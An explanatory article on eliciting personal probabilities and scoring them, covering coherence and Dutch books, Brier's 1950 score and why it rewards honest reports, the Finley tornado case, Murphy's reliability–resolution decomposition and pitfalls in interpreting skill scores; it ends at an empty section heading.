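# Eliciting subjective probabilities and verifying them: proper scoring rules, the Brier score and the biases of stated beliefs

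## What does it mean to measure a belief as a probability?

A subjective probability, also called a personal probability, is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes that something is or will be so. Zero means the person is certain it is not so, one means they are certain it is, and 0.5 means they lean neither way. Savage (1949), in *Psychological Probabilities*, a short paper for the RAND Corporation, wrote of "someone's personal mental degree of certainty that the event will take place". Elicitation is the procedure of asking a respondent for such numbers and recording them. Engineers rely on it for nuclear installations, because there are few comparable plants to learn from, and statisticians use it when data are scarce. Most of the work in the field is on getting people to state the number they actually hold and finding out whether that number was any good.

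### A day's rain and a city's population

Most people learn a different sense of probability at school, in which the probability of a six is the share of sixes in an endless run of throws of a die. That definition needs something repeatable, and tomorrow happens only once. A forecaster could count how often it rained on days like tomorrow, but she would first have to decide which days are similar enough. The more features they must share with tomorrow, such as season, pressure and wind, the fewer past days qualify, and eventually none do.

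In the handbook *Uncertain Judgements*, O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006) make the same point with road deaths. If all we know about a person is that they are in England, their chance of dying on the road in the next year is about one in 20,000. Once we specify the person's age, sex, address, car and annual mileage, nobody else in the country matches the description, so there are no similar cases to count. It still makes sense to ask how likely that person is to die on the road, and people answer with a degree of belief.

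A city's population is even less like the roll of a die, because on any given day it is fixed and the respondent just doesn't know it. O'Hagan and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge, and contrast it with the aleatory uncertainty of dice. A tourist and the city's registrar can assign very different probabilities to the population exceeding one million without either being mistaken, because they know different things.

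Frequentist statisticians refuse to attach probabilities to fixed unknown quantities, while Bayesians generally accept them. O'Hagan and colleagues point out that this dispute matters less for elicitation than one might expect, since questioners nearly always ask experts about things that are at least partly one-off. Frequencies are still useful for comparison. A questioner can tell an expert to answer one-sixth if she believes the proposition as strongly as she would expect a six from a die. An asthma expert who knows that six out of seven existing drugs are claimed to improve lung function by a certain amount can start from that proportion when judging a new drug, then adjust for whatever is peculiar to it.

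The rain question calls for a single number. A forecaster who says 0.7 has also committed herself to 0.3 for a dry day. The population question calls for a whole distribution, which gives, for every possible value, the probability that the truth lies at or below it. Nobody can state infinitely many probabilities, so questioners usually ask for a few fractiles and fit a smooth curve through them. A fractile is the value below which a stated share of the person's probability lies; many statisticians say "quantile" instead. Suppose a respondent gives these five for a city she has visited once:

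| Fractile | Her value | Read aloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | "There is only one chance in a hundred that fewer people than this live there." |
| 0.25 | 600,000 | "One chance in four that it is below this, three in four that it is above." |
| 0.50 (the median) | 800,000 | "As likely to be below this as above it." |
| 0.75 | 1,100,000 | "Three chances in four that it is below this." |
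| 0.99 | 3,000,000 | "Only one chance in a hundred that it is more than this." |

The 0.25 and 0.75 fractiles are the quartiles, and together with the median they divide the range into four intervals that she thinks are equally probable. She therefore sees a 50% chance that the population is between 600,000 and 1,100,000, and a 98% chance that it is between 250,000 and 3,000,000. Her distribution is lopsided, with the upper fractiles much further from the median than the lower ones, which is reasonable for a quantity that cannot fall below zero but could be surprisingly large.

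Our respondent may never have thought about the size of this city until someone asked. O'Hagan and colleagues conclude from psychological research that people form such judgements when asked rather than having them already in mind, and that the context is likely to affect their answers. According to *The Measurement of Belief*, almost everyone who has considered the matter admits some unease about always asking for another decimal place. It is hard to see what fact about our respondent would make her median 800,000 rather than 810,000.

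Philosophers disagree about what the number assigned to a belief stands for. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, asks what it means to say that someone believes something to degree 0.69. Some writers treat a degree of belief as an explicit judgement made in the moment. Elliott treats it as an attitude that can guide people's behaviour without their being aware of it, and prefers to explain the number through its role in choices and preferences. Elliott separates this question of what numbers can represent from the practical problem of obtaining them through surveys or bets.

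To elicit a probability in practice, it is enough to assume that the respondent would stand by some number, or narrow range of numbers, after thinking it over. But in a 1971 paper on elicitation, Savage wrote that it is "by no means easy to elicit your own probabilities". He named vagueness as a major obstacle and observed that first reactions often change a good deal once people reflect on what they imply. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese commentary on that paper, reproduces the passage. Savage added that people who had experimented on themselves generally felt that practice helped, though he admitted that this would be hard to test or even to state precisely.

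### Two ways for a number to be wrong

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.9 but announces 0.7, because she was badly wrong last week and does not want to look foolish again. Her forecast misreports her belief. A colleague also believes 0.9 and says so, but it rains on only six in ten of the days when he gives that forecast. He reports his belief faithfully, but the belief overstates the chance of rain.

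The two faults need different remedies. The first forecaster needs a reason to be candid, while the second needs better information, practice with feedback, or a user who knows how to correct his numbers. The faults can also cancel out. If the second forecaster had said 0.6 on all those days out of caution, his numbers would have misstated his belief but matched how often it rained. A forecaster's record therefore doesn't prove whether he was honest.

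Savage took the separation to its extreme in another passage that Sono reproduces. He imagined an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens, and to nothing else. You would never adopt the opinions of this "perfect fool", as Savage called him, but he would be as useful as someone omniscient, because you could reverse his answers. This works only if he states his opinions as he holds them, since if he sometimes shaded them, you wouldn't know when to reverse them.

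Outcomes can test how well a stated probability fits the world, although a single outcome tests very little. If it stays dry after a forecast of rain with probability 0.7, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, since it allowed a 0.3 probability of dry weather. A single day can refute only a forecast of 0 or 1. Evaluators therefore usually collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a paper on methods for analysing forecasting performance, uses its title phrase for this agreement between forecasts and events. Two aspects of it come up constantly.

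Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days when she gives rain a probability of 0.6, and on 30% of the days when she gives it 0.3.

Resolution is how far a forecaster's stated probabilities separate occasions when the event is frequent from those when it is rare. Someone who gives a 0.3 probability of rain every morning, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration but no resolution.

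The same approach works for distributions. We learn little about our respondent from one city's population, but if she gives fractiles for a hundred cities, about half of the true figures should lie below her medians, about half between her quartiles, and only about two outside her outermost fractiles.

There is no comparable record for checking whether a stated probability matches the respondent's belief, because nobody can observe the belief directly. One indirect approach is to reward honesty with a scoring rule, a formula that gives a score or payment based on the stated probability and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. A strictly proper rule gives the respondent a reason to be truthful, provided she understands it and wants a high expected score, but it cannot show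 that she was truthful. The other indirect approach is to look for contradictions among her answers.

### Coherence and the bet

Suppose the respondent who gave the five fractiles is asked half an hour later how likely it is that the city has more than 1,100,000 inhabitants, and she says 0.4. Her 0.75 fractile was 1,100,000, which implies a probability of 0.25. Either she has changed her mind or at least one of the two answers misstates her belief, and the questioner can tell this without knowing anything about the city.

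She has broken the requirement of coherence. When a list of possibilities is exclusive (no two can both be true) and exhaustive (one of them must be true), their probabilities must sum to one. Rain and no rain make such a list, as do "below 600,000", "from 600,000 to 1,100,000" and "above 1,100,000", to which her fractiles give 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

The usual justification for measuring a belief as a probability is a betting argument that Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at independently around 1930. On this account, your probability of rain tomorrow is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. In the philosopher Hájek's example, someone who thinks a coin is as likely to land heads as tails would price a ticket paying $1 for heads at 50 cents. Philosophers use the name "Dutch book"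 for a combination of bets, each acceptable at a person's own prices, that together lose that person money whatever happens. They call anyone exposed to one incoherent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the simplest case. A person believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each for 51 cents, and a ticket pays $1 if it wins. Exactly one ticket will win, so she spends $1.02, collects $1 and loses two cents whatever happens.

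In the general case, let a person's prices for tickets on *n* exclusive and exhaustive possibilities be *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, with sum *S*. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the full set is worth $1 for certain.

- If *S* is greater than 1, the bookmaker sells her the whole set, and she loses *S* − 1.
- If *S* is less than 1, he buys the whole set from her. She takes in *S*, pays out $1, and loses 1 − *S*.

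He has nothing to exploit only when *S* = 1. If we replace our respondent's 0.25 with her later answer of 0.4, her three prices add up to 1.15, and she would lose 15 cents for every dollar at stake. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Ramsey and de Finetti's more general theorem is that a person's bets are coherent if and only if her probabilities obey the ordinary axioms for finite sums. Someone who follows those axioms is therefore safe from every Dutch book of this kind.

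Philosophers still dispute how much this proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its fuller entry on the subject that Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing, and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant to show and whether the argument can be made convincing. One difficulty is that most people would want more to sell a ticket than they would pay to buy it. Another is that the theorem assumes every dollar matters equally. A person who has just paid 51 cents for the first ticket can also foresee the loss and decline the second. Even Yates, who accepts that inconsistent probabilities expose a decision-maker to sure losses, wrote in 1982 that nobody knew how much harm they do in real life.

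The argument is perhaps best read as a diagnosis of inconsistent prices. Together, the two tickets are certain to pay one dollar, so someone who prices each at 51 cents values that dollar at $1.02. She has given two valuations of the same thing, which is a fault in her numbers even if no bookmaker ever exploits it.

Coherence is also easy to achieve. Someone who announces 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain every morning in the Sahara is perfectly coherent. Yates points out more generally that forecasts can be entirely consistent and still be worthless for anticipating what happens. People can also lie about their beliefs using coherent probabilities.

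The bet can mismeasure belief, because a respondent who guesses whether the questioner means to buy or to sell can shift her price to her advantage. De Finetti himself later turned to scoring rules, which involve no opponent whose intentions the respondent could guess.

### Three routes to the same device

Researchers in three fields arrived at proper scoring rules between 1950 and 1971, for different reasons. In weather forecasting, Brier (1950) complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that existing grading systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and he proposed a score based on squared errors that would remove the temptation. In educational testing, the problem was that guessing makes lucky pupils look knowledgeable. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, wanted pupils to state their confidence in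 every available answer. They credited Masanao Toda in Japan, van Naerssen and de Finetti in Europe and Roby in the United States with independently devising, between 1961 and 1965, procedures that reward honest statements of probability. Decision theorists, who base rational choice on personal probabilities, needed some way to find out what those probabilities are. Savage gave the general mathematical treatment in his 1971 paper, which appeared the month after he died. He was less isolated than the others, having discussed these questions with de Finetti for at least ten years, and he knew the work of the testers and the meteorologists. The earliest reference to proper scoring rules that he could find was Brier's.

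## What did Brier propose in 1950, and why does his score reward honesty?

In 1950 Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, published a three-page paper on how to grade forecasts, which meteorologists had been arguing about for more than half a century. Brier observed that forecasters were tempted to game the system, because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. His criterion was that a grading scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He conceded that this might be impossible to satisfy in general, and offered a solution only for forecasters who state probabilities.

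A case from 1884 shows how badly a scheme can fail this test. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the United States and published the percentage of forecasts that came true. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results and reports that 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, and he had missed another 23 tornadoes. If he had been paid according to the percentage correct, he would have earned more by never forecasting a tornado.

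### The formula

Suppose that on each of *n* occasions exactly one of *k* classes will occur, such as rain or no rain. On occasion *i* the forecaster gives class *j* the probability *f*ᵢⱼ, and her probabilities for the *k* classes add up to 1. Afterwards the scorer sets *E*ᵢⱼ to 1 if class *j* occurred and to 0 if it did not. Brier's score is

*P* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*f*ᵢⱼ − *E*ᵢⱼ)²

The scorer squares the difference between each class's probability and its outcome (1 if the class occurred, 0 if it didn't), adds up the squares for each occasion and averages these sums over all occasions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain scores 0 if she is always right and 2 if she is always wrong, because each wrong forecast is off by 1 on the class she was sure of and by 1 on the class that occurred. Glahn (1993) says in *Remarks preceding the award to Glenn W Brier* that Brier was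 too modest ever to call it anything but the "P score".

Most people now use a shorter version of Brier's score for events that either happen or don't. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, write it as the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability of the event and *x* is 1 if it happened and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who gives rain 0.7 and sees none is off by 0.7 on rain and by 0.7 on no rain. Brier's formula adds the squares of both errors, while the shorter one includes only the first, so with two classes the shorter score is exactly half of Brier's and runs from 0 to 1. Decker, describing a student forecasting contest, calls it the half-Brier score, but most authors call either version the "Brier score". Readers comparing published figures need to know which version was used, because someone who always says 0.5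 scores 0.5 on Brier's scale and 0.25 on the shorter one.

Either version needs an event that someone can check. Wilks explains in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that the probability of precipitation in official US forecasts refers to at least a hundredth of an inch at a particular place within a stated period. Without such a definition, two scorers could disagree about whether a drizzly afternoon counts as a 1 or a 0.

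### Ten forecasts of rain

Brier illustrated the formula with ten actual forecasts. Rain followed three of them, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 2. Because the formula squares each error, a few large misses count for much more than many small ones. The first forecast was off by 0.7 and added 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 to a total of about 1.9, roughly half the penalty for all ten. The next two were off by 0.1 and 0.2 and together added only 0.10.

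Brier judged the score of 0.19 by comparing it with what a forecaster would get by giving the same forecast every time. The table shows the calculations for his two cases and adds a third, in which the forecaster always says that rain is impossible.

| Constant forecast of rain | Penalty on each of 3 rainy occasions | Penalty on each of 7 dry occasions | Brier score (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
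| 0.3 | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 | (2.94 + 1.26) / 10 = 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 | (3.84 + 0.56) / 10 = 0.44 |
| 0 | 1² + 1² = 2 | 0 | (6 + 0) / 10 = 0.60 |

The best constant forecast is 0.3, the share of occasions on which it actually rained. In general, if the classes occur with relative frequencies *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ, the best constant forecast is those frequencies, and it scores 1 minus the sum of their squares, which here is 1 − (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.42. Nobody knows the frequencies in advance, so a forecaster with no idea which days will be wet would use the base rate from past records, which Brier assumed to be 0.2 in his example. He thought it right that 0.3 should score better than 0.2. A forecaster who can see that the coming period will be wetter than usual has useful information, even if he can't tell one day from another.

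Some later meteorologists wanted scores to be equitable, meaning that all constant forecasts should have the same expected score, since none of them distinguishes between days. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no proper score can be equitable if it averages a separate penalty for each forecast. When the chance is 0.3, a proper score must give a better expected score for saying 0.3 than for saying 0.2, while an equitable score must give the same for always saying either. Jolliffe and Stephenson considered honesty the more fundamental requirement.

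### Why the best report is the honest one

Take a single event and the one-number version of the score. A forecaster believes that the probability of rain is *p* and reports *r*, which may or may not be the same number. If it rains, her penalty is (1 − *r*)², and if it stays dry it is *r*². By her own lights the first happens with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, so she expects a penalty of

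*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

Multiplying out gives *r*² − 2*pr* + *p*, which we can rewrite as

(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term doesn't contain *r*, so her report can't change it. It is the penalty she expects because she is unsure about the rain, and it is largest, at 0.25, when she believes that rain and no rain are equally likely. The first term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes her expected penalty. Any other report raises her expected penalty by the square of the difference between *r* and *p*.

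The forecaster who believed 0.9 but announced 0.7 for fear of looking foolish had an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13. If she had reported 0.9, it would have been 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between her belief and her report. Exaggerating would also have raised her expected penalty, since a report of 1 is 0.1 away from her belief and adds 0.01. On Brier's own scale these penalties double, but her best report is still 0.9.

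We can also see the result by considering a slight increase in her report. The increase lowers her penalty at a rate of 2(1 − *r*) if it rains and raises her penalty at a rate of 2*r* if it stays dry. The possible gain is large at low values of *r* and shrinks as *r* rises, while the possible loss starts small and grows. Weighted by her probabilities, the two balance when *p*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*)*r*, which happens only at *r* = *p*.

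With more than two classes, the same algebra applies to each class separately. Misreporting then worsens a forecaster's expected score by the sum of the squared differences between her stated probabilities and her beliefs.

Brier stated the corresponding point about frequencies and constant forecasts, but did not write out this argument about belief. He said that his score encourages "unbiased estimates of the probability of each event". Mitchell and Ferro's *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* cites a 1967 paper by Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein for the proof that the score is proper.

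### What goes wrong without the squares

A forecaster usually does best to exaggerate if her penalty is the plain distance between her probability and the outcome, though this penalty may seem more natural. A forecast of 0.7 would then be penalised by 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. Mitchell and Ferro work out the expected penalty as *p* + *r* − 2*pr*, or *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*), where *p* is the probability she believes and *r* is the one she reports. This is a straight line in *r*. If *p* is above one half, the line slopes downward and the best report is 1. If *p* is below one half, it slopes upward and the best report is 0. If *p* is exactly one half, the line is flat and every report does equally well.

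Here are the expected penalties for someone who believes that the probability of rain is 0.7:

| Her report | Squared error | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error she cuts her expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Colleagues who believe 0.51 and 0.99 would also do best to say 1, so a user could not tell the three forecasts apart. Kolassa likewise points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, a tutorial for business forecasters, that extreme predictions lose the nuance that makes probabilities useful. Each step towards 1 reduces the penalty if it rains by as much as it increases the penalty if it stays dry, so a forecaster who thinks rain is the likelier outcome minimises her expected penalty by stating 1.

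Finley's tornado forecasts show the difference between squared and absolute error on real data. His yes-or-no forecasts score the same under both, because each error is either 0 or 1. On the one-number scale they score 95/2,803, or 0.034, which is worse than the 51/2,803, or 0.018, for never forecasting a tornado. Suppose Finley had instead said 0.28 whenever he forecast a tornado and 0.01 whenever he did not, which is close to how often tornadoes followed. His squared-error score would have been 0.015, better than never forecasting one, but his absolute-error score would have been 0.032, still worse. The two probabilities come from hindsight, so these scores don't estimate what Finley would have achieved. They do show that his forecasts contained information about tornadoes that was not visible in the percentage of correct forecasts and would not have been visible under absolute error.

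A proper score can also stop rewarding honesty if the scorer restricts the forecasts people may give. Many weather services publish ranges such as "10–20%", which can be scored by applying the Brier score to the midpoint. Mitchell and Ferro prove that this rewards honesty only if all the ranges have the same width. In one of their examples, one range runs from 1/8 to 1/4 and the next from 1/4 to 1/2. A forecaster who believes 0.26 belongs in the upper range, whose midpoint is 0.375, but the midpoint of the lower range, about 0.19, is closer to her belief. Her expected penalty grows with the squared distance between the midpoint and her belief, so she does better to announce the lower range, which she thinks is wrong. Rounding to the nearest 10% mostly avoids the problem, because the permitted number nearest to her belief is then also the honest one.

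### How the first forecasters did

Brier's paper also reports on a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, grouped by the probability that the forecaster had stated:

| Stated probability of rain | Share of occasions on which it rained |
| --- | --- |
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

Rain was more frequent when the forecaster gave it a higher probability, so he could tell wetter occasions from drier ones. But in each of the upper four groups, it rained less often than even the lowest probability in the group implied. When he said 80% or more, it rained half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. With 85 forecasts in five groups, some of these frequencies must be based on rather few cases, though the errors were all overestimates.

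The algebra for misreporting also gives the extra penalty for such errors if the observed frequency replaces the belief. If it rains on half of the occasions when a forecaster says 0.9, his average penalty on those occasions is 0.41 on the one-number scale. If he had said 0.5, it would have been 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the square of 0.4, the gap between his forecast and the observed frequency. It is the same whether he believed 0.9 or only reported it.

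For several months the Weather Bureau had been using the score on experimental forecasts of precipitation over six-hour periods, made by members of its Short Range Forecast Development Section. Some of them objected at first. Brier put most of the criticism down to misunderstanding, or to "the disillusionment of finding so little ability to call for precipitation with much certainty". He was defending his own invention and did not record what the critics said, though he allowed that a few of their questions needed further study. He wrote that a forecaster who hopes to do well by giving only probabilities of zero or one, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself".

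The disillusionment may have had to do with what forecasters thought their job was. Brier had argued in a 1944 Weather Bureau report, quoted by the blogger Lyons, that a forecaster's duty ends with giving accurate and unbiased probabilities. But the public wanted to know whether it would rain. In the 1960s, Stallard wrote in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that forecasters too often said a flat "rain" or "no rain" to avoid criticism, though they couldn't do so accurately.

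Stallard and his staff at the Philadelphia weather office stated probabilities four times a day from February 1963 to January 1965 and scored them with the one-number version of Brier's score. They had 1,462 forecasts for the period from 12 to 24 hours after the weather map they worked from, about seventeen times as many as Brier had. When they said 80%, it rained on 28 of 35 occasions, and when they said 70%, it rained on 22 of 32. For every group of forecasts, the frequency of rain was within ten percentage points of the stated probability. Their average score was 0.09 for this period and 0.12 for the period from 36 to 48 hours ahead. These results show that the exaggeration in Brier's table was not inevitable, though they don't show that scoring had made forecasters better, because different people made the two sets of forecasts over different periods.

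## What does an average Brier score say about a forecaster?

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain on each of 100 days. She says 0.8 on 40 days, and it rains on 28 of them. She says 0.2 on the other 60 days, and it rains on 12 of them. On the scale from 0 to 1, which applies to every Brier score below, a day scores 0.04 if the outcome she thought more likely happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The less likely outcome happened on 24 days, so her average score is (24 × 0.64 + 76 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.184.

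A rain forecaster's average Brier score is hard to interpret by itself. A poor score could reflect badly chosen probabilities, an inability to tell wet days from dry ones, or a climate in which rain is hard to predict. In the 1960s and 1970s, meteorologists worked out how to separate these causes.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Yates traces the earliest method to Sanders, who in 1963 grouped the occasions by forecast. Take all the days on which our forecaster says *f*, and let *o* be the share of them on which it rains. By the same algebra as for misreporting, her average penalty on those days is

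(*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The squared term is the penalty for miscalibration. The other term is small only if it rains on nearly all or nearly none of the days in the group. It rained on 70% of the days she forecast 0.8, so her average score on those days was 0.01 + 0.21. It rained on 20% of the days she forecast 0.2, matching her forecast, so her average score on those days was 0 + 0.16. Over all 100 days, the miscalibration term averages 0.004 and the other term averages 0.180.

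The 0.180 still mixes her ability to sort days with the climate she works in. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated them by bringing in the base rate, which is 0.4 in our example. Someone who said 0.4 every day would have scored 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. By sorting the days into a wetter and a drier group, our forecaster reduced this to 0.18, and the difference of 0.06 is her resolution. The full decomposition is

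Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

If the forecaster gives the probability *f*ₖ on *n*ₖ of *N* days, it rains on a share *o*ₖ of those days, and *b* is the base rate, the terms are:

| Term | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | (1/*N*) Σₖ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² | 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0² = 0.004 |
| Resolution | (1/*N*) Σₖ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *b*)² | 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.060 |
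| Uncertainty | *b*(1 − *b*) | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240 |

The three terms add up to 0.004 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.184. The name "reliability" is confusing, because a large reliability term is bad. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) suggests "miscalibration" instead.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that we can get the same terms without the formulas by scoring three sets of forecasts. Our forecaster's own forecasts score 0.184. If we replace each one with the frequency that followed it, so that 0.8 becomes 0.7 and 0.2 stays the same, the score is 0.180. Forecasting the base rate of 0.4 every day scores 0.240. Reliability is the 0.004 she would have gained from recalibration, and resolution is the 0.060 difference between the base-rate score and the recalibrated score.

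Resolution doesn't depend on the probabilities she gives to her groups. If she had said 0.2 on the wetter days and 0.8 on the drier ones, her resolution would still be 0.060, but her reliability term would rise to 0.316 and her score to 0.496. Her forecasts, like those of Savage's perfect fool, would still be useful to anyone who knew to reverse them.

Yates proposed another decomposition that needs no grouping:

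Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + variance of the forecasts + (mean forecast − *b*)² − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

For our forecaster this is 0.24 + 0.0864 + 0.0016 − 2 × 0.072 = 0.184. Her mean forecast was 0.44 against a base rate of 0.40, so she slightly overstated the chance of rain. The covariance is the difference between her mean forecast on rainy days (0.62) and on dry days (0.32), multiplied by *b*(1 − *b*). Yates thought this term was the most central to forecasting skill. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, reports the corresponding means for experimental forecasts of aircraft icing. For outlooks 12 to 18 hours ahead, the mean forecast was 0.59 when icing occurred and 0.45 when it didn't. For forecasts up to eight hours ahead, the means were 0.66 and 0.37, about twice as far apart, so the forecasters distinguished the two cases better.

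The variance term penalises forecasters for varying their forecasts, but anyone who distinguishes between days has to vary them somewhat. Yates calculates the least variance that could produce a given covariance, which is 0.0216 in our example. The other 0.0648 of her variance did not help her separate rainy days from dry ones.

### Drawing the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. Our forecaster's point at (0.2, 0.2) is on the diagonal, where forecasts and frequencies agree. Her point at (0.8, 0.7) is slightly below the diagonal because it rained less often than she forecast. A horizontal line at 0.4 marks the base rate.

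Murphy's reliability term is the average over days of each point's squared vertical distance from the diagonal, and his resolution term is the same average for distances from the horizontal line. A group of forecasts beats the base rate if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line, as both of her points are. People usually add bars showing how often the forecaster used each probability, since a point far from the diagonal matters little if it represents three days out of a hundred.

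A forecaster who always states the base rate has a perfect reliability diagram, with a single point on the diagonal, but can still score much worse than one who distinguishes between cases. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, where the event has a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Saying 0.5 every time gives an average Brier score of 0.25, while stating the correct probability for each kind would give 0.09. Recalibration cannot reduce this difference of 0.16, because it can only change the number assigned to all cases that received the same forecast, and here every case received the same forecast.

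### Skill and the difficulty of the questions

The skill score compares a forecaster with a reference forecast, usually the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the reference has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. Our forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.184/0.24 = 0.23. When the reference is the base rate, skill equals (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty. If the scorer calculates the base rate from the same days he is scoring, the divisor depends on the outcomes and the skill score is no longer exactly proper, though this flaw shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

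We need some such comparison because a forecaster can get a low score on rare events without knowing anything about individual cases. If something happens on 1% of occasions, a person who always says 0.01 scores 0.0099. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians who assessed different groups of patients and scored 0.13 and 0.23. In the first group 10% of patients had the disease, so giving every patient that probability would have scored 0.09. In the second group 45% had it, and the same method would have scored 0.2475. The skill scores are therefore −0.44 and 0.07, which puts the second diagnostician ahead despite the worse Brier score.

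In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) says that medical researchers still make this mistake. Hoessly simulated patients whose true risks came from models fitted to US health survey data, in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Predictions that gave every person's exact risk of smoking had a median score of 0.168. Predictions of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high for everyone scored better, with a median of 0.064, even though they put the average risk at more than double its true value.

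For the same reason, a low score doesn't prove good calibration. Hoessly lists the belief that it does as another misreading. The score also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. When true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, predictions that were 0.1 too high had the same median score, 0.176, as predictions that were randomly 0.1 too high or too low. The average prediction was about 0.1 too high in the first case and correct in the second. Hoessly recommends reporting a calibration measure alongside the score.

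A score of exactly zero should arouse suspicion, though some readers take it as the sign of a perfect model. It requires predictions of only 0 and 1 that all turn out correct, and hardly any patient's risk is really 0 or 1. A model that scores no better than the base rate may still be useful. Hoessly drew samples of 300 patients with risks between 0 and 0.2 and used each patient's exact risk as the prediction. In 6% of these samples, the predictions scored worse than the base rate.

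Skill scores correct for the base rate but not for everything that makes questions hard. In two of Hoessly's simulations the event happened half the time, so always predicting the base rate scored 0.25 in both. Where true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, predictions with errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179, a skill of 0.28. Where the risks clustered around one half, perfect predictions scored 0.200, a skill of 0.20. Nobody can observe the true risks in real data, so two groups of patients with the same base rate may differ in how their risks are spread without anyone knowing. The safest comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

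Siegert considers the base rate a poor reference forecast if the series has a trend or seasonal pattern that anybody could exploit. Where winters are wetter, for example, a forecaster can show positive skill over the annual base rate just by giving rain a higher probability in winter.

### Mixed questions and chosen questions

The base rate is meaningful for rain, but in a tournament whose questions range from elections to epidemics, it depends on how the organisers happened to word them. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to ten unrelated events and all ten happen. Her score is 0.01, the base rate is 1, and uncertainty and resolution are both zero, so her skill is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Now suppose the organisers had worded five of the questions to ask whether the event will *fail* to happen. She answers 0.1 to those, and her score is still 0.01. But the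 base rate is now 0.5, uncertainty and resolution are both 0.25, and her skill is 0.96.

Merkle and Hartman ran into this problem with a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They propose calculating the decomposition under many ways of labelling the answers and averaging the results. Their method requires every forecaster to have answered the same questions at the same times. If some skip questions, the analyst has to fill in the missing forecasts or use a statistical model that allows for them.

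Skipping questions can change a forecaster's scores even if her forecasting stays the same. If our forecaster had published only her 0.2 forecasts, her Brier score would have improved from 0.184 to 0.16. Her skill score would have dropped from 0.23 to zero, because it rained on 20% of those days and anyone who knew that could have matched her by saying 0.2 every time. On the 0.8 days alone, her skill score is slightly negative. All her skill lay in telling the two kinds of day apart. Both the raw score and the skill score can therefore mislead when people choose their questions. Comparing two forecasters only on questions that both answered removes the difference in difficulty, though each may still have picked subjects they knew well.

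### Few forecasts and arbitrary bins

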